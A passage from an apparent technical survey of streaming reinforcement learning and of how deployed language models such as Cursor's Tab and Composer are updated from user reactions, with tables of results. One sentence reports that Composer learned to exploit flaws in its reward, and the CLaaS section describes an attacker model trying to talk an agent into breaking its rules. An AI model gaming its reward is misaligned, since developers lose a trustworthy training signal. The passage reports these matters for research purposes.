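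The scores below are medians across tasks. A score of 0 means no better than random play, and 1 means the best average result of any method in the comparison. Stream-SARSA and Stream-RAC are two of Elsayed and colleagues' Stream-X algorithms, and each uses one configuration for all its tasks.

| Method | Stored transitions | Atari | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1 | under 0.001 | |
| Q-learning | none | 0.148 | |
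| SAC | 1 | | 0.044 |
| PPO | 1 | | 0.072 |
| Incremental actor-critic | none | | 0.003 |
| DQN | 1 million | 0.662 | |
| SAC or PPO, whichever did better on the task | 1 million or 2,048 | | 1.0 |
| Stream-SARSA | none | 0.975 | |
| Stream-RAC | none | | 0.519 |

Elsayed and colleagues call this failure the stream barrier. Restoring a large buffer removes it, but small and moderate buffers still gave poor results. The researchers chose the configurations in short trial runs. This could have favoured settings that learn fast and fail later, but that seems unlikely to explain scores this close to zero.

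Stream-SARSA's 0.975 is less impressive than it looks, because scores on each game are measured against the method that came first, which can be Stream-SARSA itself. On the control tasks, SAC or PPO with stored experience came first at least half the time, so streaming still reduced performance there, even with the best available methods.

### How Stream-X controls an update

Stream-X starts from the actor-critic trace described earlier and adds three kinds of control.

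The first normalises the signals. The learner subtracts a running mean from each input and divides by a running standard deviation. It also divides each reward by the running standard deviation of a discounted sum of past rewards,

$$U_t = \gamma U_{t-1} + r_t$$

The critic predicts discounted sums of rewards, so their scale matters more than the scale of a single reward. If rewards are independent with a standard deviation of 1 and γ = 0.99, the standard deviation of $U_t$ is about 7, and the learner divides each reward by 7. $U_t$ sums past rewards because the future rewards that the critic predicts aren't available yet. Elsayed and colleagues prove that the discounted sums of past and future rewards have the same variance if the rewards' mean and correlations stay constant over time.

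Layer normalisation similarly rescales the values entering each hidden layer's activation function to mean 0 and variance 1, so later layers don't have to keep adjusting to a new scale. Stream-X also starts with 95% of the weights at zero. Dissimilar inputs then share fewer active connections, so an update for one interferes less with the other early in training.

The last part is an optimiser, the rule that turns a proposed change into an actual one. For each weight, the proposed change is $u_t = \delta_t z_t$, the temporal-difference error times the trace. The optimiser divides it by a fading record of its recent maximum:

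$$m_t = \max\big(|u_t|,\ \beta\, m_{t-1}\big)$$

The weight then moves by

$$\Delta w_t = \frac{\alpha\, u_t}{m_t + \varepsilon}$$

Here β is the fraction of the record kept at each step, not the trace decay, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Since $m_t$ is at least as large as $|u_t|$, no weight moves by more than the step size α in a single update.

Suppose the proposed change to a weight has been 0.1 for a long time, jumps to 10 for one step, and then returns to 0.1. The table shows how far the weight moves, in multiples of α, under the Stream-X optimiser, plain gradient updates and RMSProp. RMSProp is a common optimiser that divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, here keeping 0.999 of the average at each step.

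| Proposed change | Plain update | RMSProp | Stream-X optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, before the spike | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, the spike | 10 | 30.2 | 1 |
| 0.1, after the spike | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

RMSProp makes too large an update when a spike arrives because only a thousandth of the squared spike enters the average that limits that update. The Stream-X optimiser accounts for the whole spike when it sets the size of the same update.

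The drawback is slow learning afterwards. Elsayed and colleagues set β to 0.99995, so the record takes about 13,900 steps to halve. In this example, ordinary changes would need about 92,000 steps to regain their full effect. That is a small part of a robot simulation, but a coding assistant that serves one developer and updates every ten minutes would need almost two years of uninterrupted work to take that many steps. It would probably need a smaller β so that the record fades faster.

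The limit also applies only to individual steps. A thousand updates in the same direction can still move a weight by 1,000α, so the optimiser doesn't solve the problem of correlated data. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, when they trained streaming agents to predict their own next internal representations as well as rewards. The extra task was meant to extract more from each observation, but the correlated stream made it unstable.

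Nilaksh and colleagues stabilised it by keeping a running average of that task's past gradients and removing the part of each new gradient that pointed in the same direction as the average. If the average points along (1, 0), a new gradient of (0.9, 0.3) becomes (0, 0.3). Agents then learned faster in most of the games. They didn't change the reward-driven updates, which seems wise because a direction that keeps recurring there may be what the agent needs to learn.

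### Which parts matter

Elsayed and colleagues removed one part at a time and found that the damage depended heavily on the task. A simulated humanoid needed both layer normalisation and normalised inputs. A four-legged "ant" robot became unstable and collapsed without the optimiser. In the Atari game Frostbite, removing layer normalisation, input normalisation, reward scaling or traces hurt performance, whereas in Enduro only removing the optimiser made much difference. These results support using the parts together, but a different combination might work just as well.

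A later method needs some of them less. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, choose how much the policy should change and then work out the step size that would do it. In the simplest version, without a trace, the step size is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\eta}{\bar A_t \lVert g_t \rVert^2}$$

where $g_t$ is the score, $\bar A_t$ is the average size of recent advantages, and η is the typical intended change in the action's log-probability. The actual change was usually close to the intended one. In three robot tasks, it was between 94% and 103% of the target for all but the most extreme 2% of steps.

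The scores below are average returns on the humanoid task for this method and for an earlier version of Stream-AC, the actor-critic member of the Stream-X family.

| Removed part | Intentional updates | Earlier Stream-AC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,227 | 4,920 |
| Reward scaling | 5,534 | 1,011 |
| Sparse starting weights | 2,503 | 610 |
| Layer normalisation | 2,776 | 651 |
| Input normalisation | 718 | 382 |

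Intentional updates largely replace reward scaling, because dividing by $\bar A_t$ already adjusts for the size of the rewards. They don't replace input normalisation.

Controlling the change in the policy would make the tokens a language model is most certain of cause the largest weight changes. For example, a weight might control a yes-or-no choice. If "yes" has a probability of 0.5, its score is 0.5, and an average-sized advantage moves the weight by η/0.5 = 2η. If "yes" has a probability of 0.99, its score is only 0.01, and the same advantage moves the weight by 100η. Such large changes could affect the model's behaviour elsewhere, a danger Sharifnassab and colleagues acknowledge for any network whose weights are used in many situations.

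The rule can also favour a choice just because it is common. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.9 and both answers have the same positive advantage, so the policy should not change. An ordinary score update averages to 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Under the simple intentional rule, the average movement is 0.9η/0.1 − 0.1η/0.9 ≈ 8.9η towards "yes". A baseline that is slightly off would therefore make the model more and more predictable. Sharifnassab and colleagues found no harm from this reweighting, but their experiments involved robots and games, where few actions are as predictable as the next word of a stock phrase.

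### Adapting to changed conditions

A streaming learner should have an advantage when the world changes, because it has no store of outdated experience. Elsayed and colleagues tested this by switching the floor under the ant robot between high and low friction every 2 million steps, without telling the learner. Over ten periods and 60 runs, Stream-AC recovered every time. Each time a friction level returned, it did at least as well as it had the time before.

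SAC learned to walk on the first floor, collapsed at the first switch and never properly recovered. PPO avoided the collapse but didn't improve in the way Stream-AC did. Outdated experience can explain only part of SAC's failure, because its buffer of a million transitions refilled halfway through each period. Smaller buffers helped in some periods but didn't restore lasting adaptation. Stream-AC's advantage may therefore come as much from Stream-X's normalisation and optimiser as from streaming.

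Elsayed and colleagues also ran Stream-AC for 11 hours on a physical robot in a working laboratory, where people moved around and daylight faded. The robot had to face a target direction. After six hours it still had a steady error, but after ten the error had almost disappeared. They did not compare Stream-AC with another algorithm in this demonstration, and the robot returned to a random position every two minutes. However, the design resembles an adapter on a language model, because a large pre-trained vision network stayed fixed while a smaller network learned on top of it.

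*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* is closer to the case of a language model because it starts with policies that already work. The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO, then switched to streaming updates. After 500,000 steps under familiar conditions, they disabled a leg, moved the goals or made the floor slippery. The table gives the highest success rate during the next 1.5 million steps, averaged over five runs.

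| Method | Disabled leg | Moved goals | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no updates | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with batches | 41% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Streaming with Adam | 19% | 11% | 3% |
| Streaming with the earlier Stream-X optimiser | 94% | 81% | 42% |
| Adaptive version of that optimiser, with layer normalisation | 86% | 85% | 68% |

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, did badly partly because its updates were too conservative for the policy to adapt. The researchers had to tune it that way to stop it from ruining the policy under familiar conditions. The Adam version also had no trace, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser.

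The peak success rates overstate typical performance because each is the best of about 150 checks. Averaged over the whole period, the last method in the table succeeded 54%, 44% and 28% of the time. Robot arms were even harder. With the settings from the walking task, every method's performance quickly collapsed before anything had changed. After retuning, the best one learned to push a cube to a new goal with a peak success rate of 78%, but then fell to about 20%, so a developer who saw only the early recovery would have wrongly judged it a success. A humanoid with impaired joints reached only 25% at moving a box, compared with 8% without learning.

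### Losing the ability to learn

A network can avoid sudden collapse and still become worse at learning over time, which is called plasticity loss. This differs from forgetting because the network may keep its old skills but fail to acquire new ones.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) give the best-known demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained an image network on a long series of equally difficult tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. It classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did no better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers. Since the tasks hadn't become harder, the network must have become worse at learning.

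The same thing can happen when the task never changes. PPO got better at making the ant robot walk for about 3 million steps, then declined until it failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they hardly responded to any input. Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline with a penalty on large weights and with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a tiny fraction of little-used units to random starting values. In the later robotics analysis, resets of this kind sped up recovery after the goals moved but hurt performance more than any other method while conditions were familiar.

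The evidence on normalisation is mixed. Dohare and colleagues found that both normalisation and Adam made plasticity loss worse, but layer normalisation helped in most of the streaming experiments. The networks and tasks were different, so both findings may be right.

Plasticity loss also affects language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each rotation, they copied the model and measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese. Training on the other languages helped at first, especially in larger models, but eventually all the models learned more slowly. Three small models trained on a constant mixture of the languages also lost plasticity, so sudden changes of task are not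 the only cause.

Larger models lasted longer. For a model with $P$ parameters (leaving out the table that represents its vocabulary), the decline began after about

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \times P^{0.83}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens. With the unrounded exponent of 0.8269, this gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a billion parameters and about 10 trillion for 8 billion. The second figure extrapolates to a model 25 times as large as any they tested.

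For a streaming learner, the limit of 10 trillion tokens may be better measured in updates. Each update in the experiment averaged half a million tokens, so 10 trillion tokens means about 20 million updates. An assistant that updated shared weights after every 500-token turn would make 20 million updates in only 10 billion tokens. If 10,000 developers each had 1,000 turns a month, they would reach that number in two months. Nobody knows whether tokens or updates matter more, and pre-training may already have brought a model much of the way to the limit. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe the effect as relatively small, so a model past the limit would still learn, only less efficiently.

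### Learning what to remember

Most streaming experiments give the learner everything it needs in the current observation. When the learner has to remember something, it also has to learn what to store, and discarding past data makes this difficult. Recurrent networks, which carry a memory vector from step to step, usually learn by working backwards through stored steps, but a streaming learner can go back only one step.

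Farr, Reddi and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, used a method that works forwards instead. Real-time recurrent learning maintains a matrix $S_t$ that records how each weight has affected the current memory $h_t$:

$$S_t = J_t S_{t-1} + I_t$$

$I_t$ is the weights' direct effect at this step, and $J_t$ is how the old memory affects the new one. For an ordinary recurrent network with $n$ memory units, the computation per step grows as $n^4$, which is about a trillion operations for 1,000 units. Farr and colleagues made the computation practical by using a network in which each memory unit feeds back only into itself. The eligibility trace then assigns credit as before, using the more complete gradient.

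In one test, the agent saw a cue and had to repeat it after a delay. Networks that could look back only one step failed once the delay exceeded 16 steps, while the new method scored near the maximum with delays of up to 48 steps. On simulated robots with some sensor readings hidden, the new method matched or beat PPO with batches in two of eight tests, did worse in five and failed to learn in one.

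The matrix also becomes outdated because it contains effects calculated with earlier weights. Farr and colleagues show that the resulting error is at most proportional to $\rho/(1-\rho)^2$ times the size of an update, where $\rho$ is the share of the memory that is kept at each step. Raising $\rho$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this limit 110 times as large, so a longer memory requires smaller updates, just as a longer trace does.

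A transformer mostly avoids this problem because its memory is the text in its context window. Ordinary backpropagation can compute gradients through all of that text, although this requires processing the text again. Real-time recurrent learning would matter more for a language model that compressed months of work into a fixed-size memory.

### How much of this applies to language models

A language model can learn from one text at a time without becoming unstable. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, pre-trained models this way and found that the usual instability came largely from a badly chosen decay rate in the Adam optimizer. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, and at a fixed decay rate, a smaller batch makes that average cover less text. They adjusted the decay rate to keep the average's half-life in tokens constant.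 For a 124-million-parameter model, going from 512 texts per update to one means changing the decay rate from 0.95 to 0.95^(1/512) ≈ 0.9999. With this change, the model trained on single texts learned about as well as with larger batches and was less sensitive to its other settings.

But this was next-word prediction, where every token in a text supplied a correct answer to learn from and the trainer could draw texts from a broad collection. A deployed assistant may get one unreliable reward for a whole turn, followed by another turn on the same bug. The slower decay also makes a rare spike more dangerous. By the same calculation as before, RMSProp with a decay of 0.9999 could move a weight by up to 100 times the step size.

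Transformers already have some of what Stream-X adds, while other parts would need changes:

| Part of Stream-X | Position in a language model |
|---|---|
| Input normalisation | Less necessary, since inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary |
| Layer normalisation | Already standard |
| Reward scaling | GRPO scales rewards within a group; a stream would need running statistics |
| Sparse starting weights | Not possible for pre-trained weights, but possible for a new critic |
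| Bounded optimiser | Adam is usual and lacks the same limit |
| Critic | Missing from GRPO, so the developer would have to train one |

The bounded optimiser is the most promising part to transfer, but it limits how much each weight can change, not how much the model's behaviour can change. To a first approximation, an action's log-probability can change by at most α times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in its score. Stream-AC's control networks have tens of thousands of weights, and an adapter can have 40 million. If the entries were about the same size in both, the same α could change the adapter's behaviour about a thousand times as much.

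The earlier Stream-X optimiser has the opposite problem. It divides every update by the sum of the trace's absolute values, so each weight moves less as the network grows. If the trace had 40 million equal entries, each weight would move by at most about 0.00000001 per update at the optimiser's usual settings. Elsayed and colleagues replaced it partly for this reason. A language model would need a new step size with either optimiser, and the robot-arm experiments suggest that a poor choice can quickly ruin a working policy.

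A pre-trained model starts with most of the skills it needs, but even the pre-trained walking robot had 1.5 million steps to adapt. At one turn every ten minutes, a single developer would take more than 28 years to provide that many steps, while 10,000 developers would take about a day. Streaming updates to a large model may therefore be more practical with shared weights than with a separate adapter for each user, although one bad update would then affect everyone.

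Elsayed and colleagues tested only simple fully connected and convolutional networks, and they left residual networks, which include transformers, to future work. Their benchmark tasks were also episodic. Stream-X shows that a network can learn without stored experience, but we know almost as little about how it behaves in a continuing task as about how it behaves in a language model.

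## How deployed language models are updated from use today

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates language models several times a day from its users' reactions. It avoids the instability of learning from single experiences by averaging over very large batches. Research systems can change the weights after as few as 16 samples, but their developers have so far tested them on simulated users, text games and benchmark tasks.

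### Learning from accepted code

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they turn these reactions into rewards. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

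$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore maximizes its reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for further suggestions the model might make elsewhere in the code.

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor trained Tab itself rather than a separate filter to hide weak suggestions, because the model already has a much richer representation of the code than such a filter. GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, had a filter of this kind in 2022. It combined 11 features, such as the programming language, into a score and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%.

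Cursor trains its Tab model with a policy gradient, which needs on-policy data, so it releases each checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) to users and collects their reactions before calculating the next update. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so roughly 25 to 33 million arrive during each cycle, although Tab doesn't make a suggestion every time.

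The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but rejected fewer. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, 100 old suggestions would become 79 new ones, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. The comparison is between two finished models, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from updating every two hours rather than, say, every week.

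A high acceptance rate can also be misleading. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also optimises for the number of accepted characters that remain in the code.

Tab's reward reflects very little of what happens after a programmer responds to a suggestion. Behdin and colleagues describe its objective as a single-step reward, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. If a programmer accepts a suggestion and finds a bug in it a week later, the reward for that suggestion is still 0.75.

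### From suggestions to coding sessions

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code over many turns. Developers usually train such agents in simulated environments, as Golubev and colleagues did. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that it is much easier to simulate the computer than the person supervising the agent, so they also train Composer on real sessions.

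In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then updates all the model's weights, tests the new checkpoint for regressions and releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Jackson and colleagues add that the reward is noisy even with such data and that progress requires large batches.

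Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are small but useful for a product that already worked. Faster responses may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages, but are less likely to explain why more edits survived. Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward, which Cursor then had to correct.

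Most users react within an hour of an edit. As agents take on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. That would lengthen the unit of learning from minutes to hours, still far less than the months between a design decision and its consequences.

Real use has not replaced practice tasks either. Cursor trained Composer 2.5, from May 2026, on 25 times more synthetic tasks than Composer 2.

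### Learning from what the user says next

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the model behind OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's computer, from the user's reactions. A reward reduces each reaction to a number, so the method also uses what the user says the model should have done differently, such as "you should have checked the file first."

After each turn, the server waits for the user's reply or a tool's output. A second model, the judge, reads both the turn and the message that follows, then votes +1, −1 or 0 several times. The majority vote becomes the reward. A passing test counts in the turn's favour, and a user having to ask again counts against it.

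If the message contains a correction, the judge also condenses it into a short hint. The server adds the hint to the original request and calculates the probability that the same model would write each token of its answer. Training moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it. Researchers call this self-distillation because the teacher and the student are the same model, with the hint given only to the teacher. It needs only one attempt at each task and provides feedback on every token.

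For example, suppose the hint raises the model's probability for the word "check" from 0.1 to 0.6. The log-probability rises by ln 6 ≈ 1.8. Wang and colleagues limit this difference to 1 so that a poor hint can't cause a huge update. They also choose the hint that changes the model's most likely tokens the least. When hints were chosen at random instead, a 32-billion-parameter model needed an average of 16.1 sessions to learn a user's preferences, up from 12.5.

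Their main experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model and updated it after every 16 samples. Another language model played three users working on school maths: a student who wanted answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. None stated these preferences in the first message of a session. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions passed before the agent's first response met the user's preferences three times in a row. They compared the results with those of Mem0 and Cognee, two systems that keep the weights fixed and store written memories.

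| Method | Sessions needed, all users trained together | Sessions needed, each user trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

When the three users shared a model, changing the weights was clearly faster than storing memories. With separate training, the averages were almost equal, and Mem0 learned the student's preferences faster, in 13.4 sessions compared with 19.2 for rewards and hints. This fits the earlier calculation that a single user provides too little experience for weight updates. However, the preferences were very simple. The teaching assistant wanted at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted phrases such as "well done!".

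Self-distillation is harder on long sessions. AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026) summarises a talk by Ronak Malde, founder of Trajectory, a company that trains agents from production data. Malde reported that self-distillation was unstable for models of around 120 billion parameters on sessions with 50 to 100 tool calls. The teacher, which had been given a hint, kept steering the student away from the route it had already taken, so the student learned to write "wait" and "but" instead of making progress.

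Trajectory reduced the problem by weighting each step by how much the teacher and student differed. If they differed early, for instance, training concentrated on the first step. Malde said that a 120-billion-parameter model trained this way did better on long office tasks than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but gave no scores. Trajectory still updates its models in offline batches, which Malde calls "pseudo-continual" learning.

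### Turning written lessons into weights

In OpenClaw-RL, a correction becomes a hint for one turn. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that collects lessons from many interactions before changing the model's weights. The method requires no reward, only a text description of what happened after each action.

First, the deployed model plays a number of games. A copy on the server reads the records one at a time and adds general lessons to a growing list, such as a rule of the game it has inferred. The server then trains the model to act as if it had read the list. If $x$ is the history of a game so far, $e$ is a list of lessons and $y$ is the model's response, training minimises

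$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid e, x, y_{<t})\Big)\right]$$

The teacher is a frozen copy of the model and is given the lessons. The KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's. The model writes its own responses during training, so this data is on-policy, but the server doesn't need access to the user's environment. After 20 or 100 training steps, the improved model goes back to playing, and the next round begins.

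Dong and colleagues tested this on two small grid games without telling the model the rules. In one, the model had to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and in the other, it had to push a box to a target. The table shows the share of new maps solved when the experience was in the prompt and when it was trained into the weights.

| Model and game | Experience used | In the prompt | In the weights |
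|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, box game | None | 7.5% | |
| | Raw game records | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| | Extracted lessons | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, hole game | None | 7.3% | |
| | Lessons from the 4-billion model | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| | Its own lessons | 23.8% | 31.1% |

Training on raw records achieved almost nothing, so the extraction step mattered. The smaller model learned more from its own lessons than from a larger model's, possibly because the larger model's strategies were too difficult for it. Its responses were also about 30% shorter by the third round of the hole game.

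Training the weights worked better than adding lessons to the prompt, partly because it used more data. Each round of training used at least 1,280 game samples, whereas a list of lessons came from 50 games at most. The list also had to fit in a limited space, and its benefit levelled off as it grew. Training the weights requires a lot of play, even though each game lasts no more than five turns.

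### Learning from situations that happen once

Dong and colleagues' model could play as many games as it needed. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the agent a stream of scenarios. As in real deployment, the agent gets only one attempt at each, which rules out GRPO.

The system stores each attempt with its reward in a replay buffer. While the agent works on new scenarios, a separate program draws random samples from the buffer, updates an adapter and sends the new weights to the agent. Importance ratios correct for changes in the policy since each attempt. The system is online but not streaming, because it can use the same experience many times.

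The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter model as the agent and 100 scenarios in which the agent had to follow complicated rules while another model, the attacker, tried to persuade it to break them. An automatic check tested whether the agent had complied. The attacker adapted as the agent improved, so the agent's learning changed the later scenarios to some extent. Before any training, the attacker reduced the agent's compliance from 54.3% to 27.2%.

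Fallah and colleagues saved the agent after every 20 scenarios and measured its compliance. In the table, "new scenarios" are those the saved agent had not yet encountered, and forgetting is the drop from its best score on earlier scenarios.

| Method | New scenarios | Forgetting, in points | All scenarios, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | | | 27.2% |
| Past examples in the prompt | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
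| REINFORCE++, a variant of REINFORCE | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation (SDPO) | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

The final scores include scenarios the agent had trained on, so the scores on new scenarios are a better guide to performance in deployment. On the new scenarios, self-distillation still did far better than the other methods, and all the methods that changed the weights did better than putting examples in the prompt.

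With REINFORCE++, performance improved as the buffer kept attempts for reuse over more updates, up to 25, but training collapsed when it kept them for 50. Self-distillation could reuse attempts up to 50 updates old.

### Later consequences in Lyft's driver matching

The ride-hailing company Lyft uses an online learning algorithm, which isn't a language model, whose actions affect later situations. For example, sending a driver across town leaves one area with fewer drivers and another with more. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally et al., 2023) describes how the algorithm takes this into account.

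The algorithm learns a value for each driver's situation, based on the time, the place, and local supply and demand. This value is the driver's expected future earnings, with later earnings discounted. Suppose a $12 trip would leave a driver near the airport, with expected future earnings of $40, while a $15 trip would end in a suburb, with $25. With a discount factor of 0.95 for either trip, the airport trip is worth 12 + 0.95 × 40 = $50 and the suburb trip about $39. An algorithm that compared only fares would choose the less valuable suburb trip.

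Every few seconds, Lyft collects the waiting riders and available drivers and chooses the set of matches with the highest total score. The learner updates its values, which serve as a critic, in real time from what happens next.

Azagirre and colleagues evaluated the algorithm over several weeks with switchback experiments, which alternate between the old and new algorithms in the same market. They estimate that it let Lyft serve millions of additional riders and earn over $30 million in extra revenue each year. Lyft introduced it in all its markets in 2021.

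Lyft's problem is much easier to solve by learning than a coding assistant's. Its algorithm treats each driver as a separate agent and assumes that a trip reliably takes the driver to its destination. Thousands of drivers also pass through similar situations each day, so the algorithm can quickly learn the value of each location. A critic for a coding assistant would have to judge the future of a repository in a state that no other repository has been in.

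### Where each system cuts the stream

All these systems learn online or nearly so, but the language-model systems cut the stream into short units.

| System | Tested on | Source of the reward or target | Consequences that count | When the weights change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Real users | Accepted and rejected suggestions | That reaction and some follow-up suggestions | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |
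| Composer | Real users | Reactions to the agent's work | Mostly those within an hour | About every 5 hours |
| OpenClaw-RL | Simulated users | The judge's votes and hints | The next message | Every 16 samples |
| Online Experiential Learning | Text games | A copy that has read the lessons | Those within a game | In rounds, between periods of play |
| CLaaS | Simulated attackers | An automatic check | Those within a scenario | Repeatedly, in the background |
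| Lyft | Real drivers and riders | Drivers' earnings | All later earnings, discounted | In real time |

None of the five language-model systems learns from an undivided stream of experience, and no description of them mentions an eligibility trace. Tab would reward the February settings file when the developer accepted it and would never revise that reward after the March conflict. OpenClaw-RL would penalise whichever turn came just before the developer's complaint in March.

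Frequent updates make it harder to wait for such consequences. If Composer received a new checkpoint every five hours, a reward that arrived after a month would apply to a choice made by a policy about 140 updates old. Jackson and colleagues warn that outdated data makes training harder. A developer who updates often to stay on-policy therefore has a reason to count only quick reactions.

Written lessons could also get around the cut. A model that read the records from both February and March might work out that the shared file caused the conflict and write a rule against such files. Self-distillation could then train the rule into the weights, even though no reward had reached the February decision. This would depend on the model identifying the right cause, and Dong and colleagues' five-turn games don't test whether it can do so across months of work.

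### Changing the weights or keeping written experience

If the model can write down such a rule, it may not need new weights. Fallah and colleagues' results favour changing the weights, but they compared this with a weak form of memory. Their agent with past examples in its prompt finished slightly below the agent that didn't learn. Examples of old attacks may also help little against an attacker that keeps changing its approach.

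Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use stored experience more directly. Their method, JitRL, records each situation, the action taken and the discounted reward that followed. When the agent meets a similar situation, JitRL looks up these records and estimates the advantage $\hat A$ of each possible action. It then adjusts the frozen model's logits, the raw scores $z$ that determine the probability of each action:

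$$z'(s,a) = z(s,a) + \beta\, \hat A(s,a)$$

Here β sets the strength of the adjustment and isn't a trace decay. In one example, an agent on a shop's administration site had to find customer reviews. The frozen model gave a score of 0.90 to the "Catalog" menu and 0.70 to "Marketing", where the reviews were. The adjustment lowered the score for "Catalog" to 0.40 and raised the score for "Marketing" to 1.40. If these were the only two options, the probability of choosing "Marketing" would rise from 45% to 73%.

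JitRL solved 60.0% of a set of web tasks, compared with 46.1% for WebRL, a method that trains the weights. But JitRL used Gemini 2.5 Flash and WebRL used Llama 3.1 70B, so this comparison says little about the learning methods. Li and colleagues also ran fairer comparisons, in which both methods used the same model:

| Test | JitRL | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Web tasks, 8-billion-parameter model learning during the test | 33.0% | 27.3% |
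| Web tasks, 70-billion-parameter model with separate training tasks | 40.9% | 46.1% |
| Average score in the text adventure Zork 1, 32-billion-parameter model | 42.1 | 16.2 |

Memory did better than weight updates when there was little experience, but worse when there was a large set of training tasks. Training on those tasks cost about $9,900, compared with $200 for JitRL. In Zork, weight updates came close to JitRL with better settings and more experience, reaching an average score of 40.7 after 3,200 games, compared with JitRL's 42.1 after 50. JitRL is limited to actions the frozen model proposes.

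JitRL doesn't solve the problem of distant consequences either. Li and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.1 per step for the web tasks and 0.5 for the games, which gives effective horizons of about 1.1 and 2 steps. The judge that scores each step can take later events into account, but only within the same attempt.

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested an agent with a memory of written rules on 97 customer-service tasks for a bank. The agent attempted each task four times and could already search about 700 policy documents. When it was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times that baseline.

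These gains partly reflect the design, since the agent could write down a task's solution and reuse it when the same task returned. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system, and they didn't test weight updates. But they found that when two different models read each other's stored rules, both did better than they had without memory. A developer could therefore keep an assistant's written experience after replacing the model, which is a practical advantage over an adapter that works only with the model it was trained for.

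Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026). They gave a 9-billion-parameter model 109 tasks from four environments: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. Tasks in the same environment shared useful information. The model could keep records of its past attempts in its prompt, update an adapter, or do both. Each task's score came from the model's first attempts, before it had learned anything from that task.

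The table gives average success rates when the prompt kept the earliest records until it ran out of space. These records were either the best attempt from each round of practice, even if it failed, or only successful attempts.

| Weight updates | No records | Best attempts, including failures | Successful attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 43.5% | 49.4% |
| Self-distillation (SDPO) | 27.1% | 44.5% | 48.2% |
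| GRPO | 37.0% | 49.8% | 51.6% |

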